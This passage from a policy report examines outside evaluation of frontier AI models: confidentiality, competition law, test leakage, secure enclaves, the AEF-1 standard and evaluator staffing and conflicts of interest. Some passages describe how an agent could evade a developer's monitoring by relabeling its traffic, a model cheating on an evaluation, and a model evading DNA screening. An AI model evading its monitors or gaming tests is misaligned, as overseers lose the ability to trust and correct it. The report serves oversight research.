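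The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Apollo's agreement, announced at the same time, makes the rules clearer by restricting Apollo's conversations to authorized employees, but this also reduces what Apollo can learn. A better arrangement would list the subjects that employees must not discuss and name someone who can quickly answer questions about doubtful cases.

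### Classification and public-records law

When officials use secret information about a weapon to write a test question, the model's answer may have to be secret too, because a correct answer could reveal what the officials know. The developer might then not learn which abilities put its model over the threshold in Executive Order 14409, and a foreign partner such as UK AISI would need American permission to see the result.

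Officials can publish a separate version without the secrets. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can release useful findings about cyberattacks, although the model they assessed was foreign. In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu suggests that outside research centers with security clearances assess models. This would let more people look for mistakes but would not inform the public. Governments can also withhold results without classifying them, as the halt in the US center's publications showed.

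Public-records law creates a worry that a government will have to release too much. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but not from a private company, so it doesn't cover a test report in a developer's files until the developer gives an agency a copy. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, so the agency can often refuse a request. But the agency, not the developer, makes that decision, the requester can challenge it in court, and the developer may have to pay lawyers to defend its interests.

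A company can avoid this risk by showing officials a document on its own premises or describing the results in a meeting, but the agency then has no copy to consult if its staff change or a later accident makes an old result important. Illinois's exemption for unredacted audit reports gives companies one less reason to withhold the reports from officials, but it also takes away one way for the public to find out whether those officials ignored a warning. There seems to be no public case of a records request exposing a confidential AI evaluation, so companies may be acting more from caution than because of any harm they have suffered.

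### Competition law

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit competition, and an exchange of confidential plans can serve as evidence of such an agreement. A rival that sees a test result for an unreleased model learns how strong the model is and can estimate when it might be released. If both companies then delayed their releases, the authorities might ask whether they had agreed to do so. A company's lawyers can remove that risk by forbidding the exchange, and they are not held responsible for dangers the other company misses.

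The Frontier Model Forum's agreement shows one way to share information under this law, because it covers flaws, threats and dangerous abilities, which have less to do with prices or release plans. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided part of the problem in 2025 by testing only models already on the market. Companies can also report to a third party instead of to each other, as they did in METR's joint risk assessment.

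Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shielded companies from antitrust claims and public-records requests when they shared information about cyber threats. A newly discovered jailbreak might count as cyber threat information, but a general measure of a model's abilities probably would not. A comparable law for AI could list the kinds of safety results it protects and exclude prices, customers and release dates, which rivals have no safety reason to exchange.

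### Results that would help an attacker

An evaluation result may need two versions, one for the public and one for those who can fix the problem. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of the model without safeguards found a way to evade certain screening systems, though it would be inconvenient for a malicious person to use in practice. The public summary discloses the problem and roughly how serious it is, but omits the method, which a screening company would need to fix its system.

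SecureBio decides what to withhold by checking a list of hazardous topics and consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. Because SecureBio makes this decision itself, a developer cannot hide an embarrassing result by labelling it dangerous. But readers have to trust SecureBio's judgment, because nobody can show that withholding a detail was right without publishing it.

### Tests that lose value once they leak

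Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a test and its answers, the next model may get a high score by remembering them. The International Network published the prompts from its second joint exercise so that others could repeat the work, but a later model may have trained on them. Evaluators risk leaks even if they publish nothing, because a developer can keep a copy of any question sent to a model on its computers.

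SecureBio's contracts forbid developers from training models on its tests, and it doesn't share the solutions to its private tasks. It reports overall scores instead of results for each task, so that developers cannot tune a model to specific questions. It also puts "canary strings", unique sequences of characters, into its test files. Developers can remove files containing these strings from their training data, and a model that can reproduce one was probably trained on the test.

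SecureBio also keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with no one. Suppose a model solves 80% of the shared tasks and 60% of equally hard tasks in the holdout set. With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so chance would rarely produce a 20-point gap. With 20 tasks in each, the standard error is about 14 points, and chance could plausibly explain the same gap. An evaluator therefore needs many tasks to detect a leak this way, and expert tasks are expensive to write.

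In July 2026, NIST began a program in which developers volunteer their models to be tested on data the developers cannot see (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment and uses the same data and scoring for every participant. This makes the results easier to compare and protects the test questions, but other researchers cannot check the questions for mistakes.

### Reports for different readers

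Several of these obstacles would matter less if an evaluator did not have to send everyone the same report. Kalkar and colleagues propose five levels:

1. The company and the body that licenses the evaluator receive the full report. A regulator or court receives it too when the company has something to correct.
2. Anyone who settles a dispute receives the parts that concern it.
3. A business that uses the model receives the findings about that use, without the developer's trade secrets.
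4. Standards bodies and policymakers receive anonymous findings from many evaluations, such as common kinds of failure.
5. The public receives a statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits.

The company could correct faults and dispute findings, but unresolved disagreements would stay on the record. The fixed public statement could also prevent some of the confusion caused by scores published without explanation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it could include all three estimates and an explanation of how each one counts cheating.

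The fourth level may be hard to achieve for frontier models. If only five developers take part and a report says that one model failed badly, readers may guess which one. The first level depends on a public body that can receive and understand the full report, which the Illinois law does not guarantee.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a group of AI developers, proposes a simpler scheme for tests in biology. It divides information into what the public can see, what trusted experts can see and what should stay private. A detail moves to a wider group only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create a hazard. This is sensible for a method of making a dangerous virus, because nobody can make it secret again once it is public. But the rule also keeps doubtful cases private, which benefits a company that has a bad result. An outside evaluator or a government expert should therefore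 help decide which group sees what.

### A clearinghouse for warnings

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse for warnings about AI abilities that could either endanger the public or help defend it. The clearinghouse would collect these warnings and pass them to those who need them. The proposal follows the way security researchers privately report software flaws so that someone can fix them before the public finds out. A developer that found a new hacking ability in a model, for example, could tell the clearinghouse, which would alert the agencies and companies that protect the likely targets.

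*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that Congress give this job, and the funding for it, to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the information leaks or becomes public.

Such a clearinghouse would ease the competition problem, because developers would report to the government and not to rivals. It could also remove names and dangerous details before passing on a warning. But the choice of bureau is awkward because it administers American export controls. After the Commerce Department imposed such controls on Anthropic's models in 2026, a developer might fear losing its foreign customers if it reported honestly. The clearinghouse would probably receive more voluntary reports if it were separate from the officials who restrict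 sales, or if the law limited how those officials could use a report.

Congress does not appear to have created a clearinghouse by early December 2026. Early access for trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 serves part of a clearinghouse's purpose, but only for cyberattacks.

### Keeping both the model and the test private

The US center's project with OpenMined addresses a different difficulty: the developer does not want to hand over its model, and the evaluator does not want to hand over its questions. One technique for such cases uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot easily look into. In general it works like this:

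1. The two sides agree on a program that will run the test and on what it may release.
2. The enclave proves cryptographically that it is running exactly that program.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed output, such as a score.

This could let a government use sensitive questions on a private model, or let a university test a model without receiving a copy. But if only a score comes out, nobody can read the transcripts to check whether the model cheated or the test was faulty. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator might have received any of three very different numbers. The two sides could agree to release a sample of transcripts, but that would reveal part of what they wanted to protect. They could also use a second model to check the transcripts for cheating inside the enclave,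 but they would then have to trust its results.

The technique seems best suited to short questions with clear answers and least suited to long agent tasks, where people most need to see what happened. The right to publish also still depends on the contract. The project does not seem to have published any results yet.

### AEF-1

The remedy furthest along is AEF-1, a voluntary standard from 2025 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluation. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes how it applies the main requirements:

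- It asks for a version of the model close to the one due for release and for another without safeguards, and discloses which versions it received.
- It accepts no funding that depends on the results, and discloses any other conflicts of interest.
- It controls the methods, the analysis and the wording of its public report.
- It publishes the settings and tools it used, and how long it had access.
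- It lets the developer identify business secrets but not remove bad results, and says whether any redactions affect the conclusions.

The fourth requirement makes a score easier to interpret, and the last lets readers judge how much a redaction matters without seeing what was redacted. Neither requires a new law or technology, and several evaluators have already adopted the standard.

The AEF-1 standard binds evaluators but not developers. SecureBio had far less time to test GPT-6 Astra than the standard's 20 business days, and OpenAI provided a day less than it had agreed. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the lack of time, so readers knew to be careful with the result, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

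Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators and that only a legal duty would change this. An evaluator that insists on 20 days of access may get none, and the developer can turn to a less demanding evaluator. A regulator or a large customer could give AEF-1 more force without a new law by refusing to rely on evaluations that don't meet it.

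## Why evaluation staff are hard to share

A regulator can refuse to rely on a weak evaluation only if someone on its staff can recognize one. People mostly learn to recognize weak evaluations by running tests. In the International Network's pilot, for example, the institutes had to compare code and transcripts to find out why their scores differed. A newcomer can learn from a manual that transcripts should be read, but not every fault to look for in them.

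Some evaluation skill is specific to one company's systems. Charnock and colleagues point out that the staff who build and run a developer's safeguards know things that nobody has written down. Their example is METR's test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. The monitoring covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could escape it by changing a single setting that relabeled its traffic. METR wrote that some of the flaws it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A former Anthropic engineer might have had that knowledge on the first day. Hiring or borrowing such people is therefore the quickest way to spread the skill, but pay, shareholdings, security rules and politics make this difficult.

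### What the jobs pay

Public bodies pay much less than developers for similar expertise.

| Employer | Post and date | Annual pay | Company shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Technical staff, 2025 | About £65,000–£145,000 | No |
| US federal agencies | Legal ceiling for most salaried posts, 2025 | $195,200 | No |
| American universities | Minimum for a new researcher on a federal health fellowship, 2025 | About $62,000 | No |
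| OpenAI | Head of preparedness, December 2025 | $555,000 | Yes |

The posts differ in seniority. OpenAI was looking for a senior manager to run its work on dangerous capabilities, while the university figure is a minimum for people who have just finished a doctorate, and computer scientists often earn more. The maximum government salaries are more informative. At $1.30 to the pound, the top of UK AISI's range is about $190,000, close to the American limit. On its ordinary pay scale, neither government could have offered an experienced evaluator anything close to OpenAI's salary, even before counting the shares.

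Non-profits have no such ceiling, though they cannot offer shares either. If METR spread the $71 million it raised in 2026 over three years and a staff of 50, it would have about $470,000 a year for each person, including computing and office costs. METR can therefore compete for staff in a way the US center cannot, but most evaluators have no comparable donors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". A researcher who leaves a developer for a small evaluator without one gives up job security as well as salary.

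### Unsold shares

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares. Most of the leading developers have been private companies, so employees usually cannot sell their shares until the company organizes a sale or goes public. Koivula and Tlaie warn that evaluators recruited from AI companies may therefore still own part of the business they assess.

Suppose an engineer who holds $2 million of a developer's shares joins a public institute on $190,000 a year. If a damaging report reduced the developer's value by 5%, the engineer would lose $100,000, more than half a year's pay. An honest engineer might ignore this, but readers of a favorable report could reasonably wonder whether the shares had influenced it.

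Selling the shares removes the conflict, but the engineer gives up any later gains. If the shares would have doubled in value during a two-year posting, the engineer loses out on $2 million, or more than ten years of the new salary. The sale may also bring a large tax bill, though American officials who have to sell can often postpone it by putting the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. If the shares can't be sold, forfeiting them may be the only way to get rid of them. The engineer also loses any shares the company had promised but not yet handed over.

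The alternative is to keep the shares and stay away from any work that affects them. American criminal law requires federal employees with such holdings to stay away, and it counts the holdings of a spouse or young child as the employee's own. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar rule for private evaluators, under which anyone who owns shares in a company directly, or whose immediate family does, should take no part in evaluating it. This works well in a large organization with many clients, but in a team of six that evaluates one developer, the person who has to step aside may be the only one who understands the developer's training systems.

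A secondment, in which an employer lends someone to another organization for a fixed time, makes the conflict of interest harder to avoid. An engineer on loan from an AI developer to a government institute normally keeps their shares in the developer and expects to return to the same managers. The engineer could safely teach officials how to run tests, or help them examine other kinds of software, but should not evaluate a model made by the developer or its competitors.

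### Clearances, nationality and slow hiring

Tests that use secret information require staff with security clearances. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, and federal agencies generally hire only citizens for permanent posts. Britain's civil service is open to more nationalities, but its standard clearance for secret material usually requires about five years' residence in the country. A Canadian who has spent three years testing models in San Francisco could therefore join METR, a non-profit, but would struggle to do classified work for either government. Export controls like those the US imposed on Anthropic's models in 2026 could prevent that person from working with a model even there.

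Security clearances also take time, and public hiring is slow even without them. American federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a post. Leading developers release a new model roughly every two months, so the model that led an agency to open a post may be out of date before the new evaluator starts.

Officials face limits on their work after they leave government. Former American officials can usually take a job at a company, but they may never represent it before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they handled personally. Senior British civil servants need approval for outside jobs for up to two years after leaving. These rules deter officials from doing favors for future employers, but they also make a short spell in government less attractive to someone who plans to return to industry.

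### Collin Burns and the US center

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the US center. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, he moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the post, as conflict-of-interest rules require of a candidate from industry, but was pushed out four days into the job.

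The government was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which began when the two sides failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use the company's AI in classified settings (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the dispute went to court. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to the company. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, also citing the Post, says Burns was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked at Anthropic.

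The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started, but in both he lost the post within days for no stated fault of his own.

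The administration's concern had some basis. The center was renegotiating its testing agreement with Anthropic that spring, and its director would have had access to secret tests and to models from Anthropic's competitors. Someone who gives up shares in a former employer may still have friends there and believe the company was right in its dispute with the Pentagon. Officials may have doubted that Burns would take the government's side.

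The reply to this concern is that Burns had already dealt with the conflict that rules can address, and that the government could have managed the rest, for example by having a deputy make decisions about Anthropic. The center soon had agreements with five companies, so if Burns had stepped aside for both of his former employers, he would have had no say over two of the five. Still, the center could have kept his knowledge of how developers train and test models. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once worked at OpenAI, so a past job at a developer was not in itself disqualifying. The government also did not avoid Anthropic altogether. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos Preview model that same month.

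Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and had no comparable ties, but stayed only three months. His departure doesn't show that Burns would have done better. The more lasting damage is probably to recruitment, because the next researcher considering a senior post at the center would certainly lose money by taking it and could lose the job within a week for political reasons.

### Secondments, fellowships and training

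Temporary postings avoid some of these problems because people can keep their old jobs. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an American university or eligible non-profit can lend someone to a federal agency for up to two years, which can be extended by up to two more. The person can stay on the university's payroll while the agency refunds some or all of the cost, which helps the agency get around its pay ceiling. Since professors rarely hold large amounts of a developer's stock, borrowing from universities also creates fewer conflicts of interest than borrowing from industry. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, advised the US institute in 2024 and then returned to the university, although he advised on policy rather than running tests.

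The government is also trying to recruit technologists for what Michael Kratsios calls "tours of duty". In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for roughly two years. Most will probably build ordinary government software, though a few might test models. Two years is short for that work. If getting a clearance and learning the job take six months, an evaluator is fully useful for only about 18 months.

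National institutes could also lend staff to one another. When Britain and the United States agreed to cooperate on testing in April 2024, they said they would explore exchanging staff. Neither has published how many people moved. In September 2026 the White House reportedly tried to keep new models from UK AISI, which suggests that British staff on loan to Washington would now have trouble getting access to those models.

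Fellowships bring in newcomers instead of moving experienced people around. GovAI, a research institute for AI policy, took on 11 research scholars in its 2025 reporting year and gave three former scholars longer-term posts. Sophie Williams, one of those three, and Zaheed Kara, one of the new scholars, later wrote the paper on embedded assessments with Charnock, who was a seasonal fellow at GovAI. The program is evidently good at producing people who can design oversight, but it doesn't teach them to run a cyber test. Three retained scholars are also too few to show where its graduates usually end up.

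Technical programs come closer to training evaluators. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months. In a survey of its alumni published in 2024, roughly three-quarters of respondents were still working on AI alignment, some independently. People who had left the field were probably less likely to reply, and the survey covered all kinds of safety research, not just evaluation. ARENA, a roughly five-week course in London, teaches participants to write evaluations with UK AISI's Inspect software. Graduates of either program can write a test but usually haven't worked on an unreleased model under a deadline, so employers still have to teach them to do that.

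Nobody seems to publish systematic figures on where evaluators go after they leave, though several well-known people have moved to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. In mid-2025 Tomek Korbak worked at UK AISI and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. By autumn 2026 both had joined OpenAI, which then dismissed them in the dispute over contact with outside evaluators. The organisation that trained the person loses their skills, but such moves can improve a developer's own tests and give outside evaluators a contact there who understands what they need.

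### Evaluators who come from the companies they judge

People also move from AI companies into evaluation and oversight. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, as did Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung of UK AISI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before launching AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits, in January 2026. METR's personal connections to Anthropic are part of the same pattern.

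In a September 2026 paper quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and AI company staff. The two groups often know the same people and belong to "similar schools of thought" about the risks of AI. Bogen and her colleagues warn that this could create an ideological "monoculture" and weaken the scrutiny evaluators provide.

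A shared outlook can undo some of the benefit of having two teams. Suppose again that a developer's tests and an outsider's tests each miss a certain danger 30% of the time. If r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

0.3² + r × 0.3 × 0.7.

With no correlation, this comes to 9%. With a correlation of 0.5, which might arise if both teams learned the same methods from the same people, it rises to 19.5%. Nobody has measured the real correlation, so these figures only illustrate how much the result could depend on it.

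The shared outlook may affect what evaluators test more than how strictly they judge it. An evaluator who agrees with developers that weapons and loss of control are the main dangers could be very strict about both and never check whether a model treats job applicants unfairly. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports a related point from the September paper, that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights.

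Charnock and colleagues answer that the pool of experts is too small to exclude everyone who has worked for a frontier developer. They consider a blanket ban impractical and undesirable. Bogen's career supports them to some extent. She helped show that Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased outcomes, later led responsible AI strategy at its parent company, Meta, and then left to run a governance lab that criticizes the industry. Working for a developer did not stop her from criticizing developers, and it presumably taught her how they make decisions.

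Hardly anyone can learn how developers train and monitor frontier models without working for one, but other expertise that evaluators need is easier to find elsewhere. Intelligence agencies employ experts in cyberattack, and Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director in late 2025, had been the AI chief at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Universities train virologists and statisticians. Kalkar and colleagues also want teams to include people who know the setting where a system will be used, such as disability advocates for a test of accessibility. A mixed team could therefore rely on a former developer employee for knowledge of training runs and let other members choose some of the questions.

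### Cooling-off periods, rotation and proficiency tests

A cooling-off period makes evaluators wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed, so they have less reason to please a future employer. American law makes senior bank examiners wait one year before working for a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a similar rule for AI evaluators could also cover the developer's competitors. That would protect trade secrets better, but because only a handful of companies train frontier models, it would also shut specialists out of almost the whole industry for a year. Many would refuse evaluation jobs unless someone paid them during the wait. A ban limited to the assessed company seems easier to defend, with a confidentiality contract to protect its secrets from rivals.

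Rotating evaluators limits the friendships they form with a developer's staff, but it can require many more people. If six evaluators sat in each of five developers and everyone had to spend every second year away from all five, the system would need 60 qualified people instead of 30. METR had at most about 50 staff in January 2026. Moving evaluators directly from one developer to the next would require fewer people, but developers fear that they could carry secrets to a rival. Each newcomer would also need time to learn the systems, and might miss a flaw like the one in Anthropic's traffic labels. Charnock and colleagues suggest a less demanding substitute, which is to have colleagues from outside the company periodically review the embedded team's findings. These reviewers would need to see enough of the underlying evidence to be able to disagree with the team.

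Kalkar and colleagues borrow another safeguard from forensic science, where laboratories check their analysts using samples with known results. They suggest mixing similar test cases into an AI evaluator's ordinary work without telling the evaluator which ones are tests. An independent body could certify evaluators who pass and retest them every few years, but no such body exists yet.

An Anthropic experiment published in March 2025 shows how such a sample might work. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. A fair proficiency test would therefore have to give every evaluator the same access, or its results would partly reflect how much the company had let each one see.

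Such tests would also let people who have never worked at a developer prove their skill. They would be less useful against a shared outlook, because sample designers from the same circle as the evaluators will plant the faults that everyone in the circle already knows to look for.
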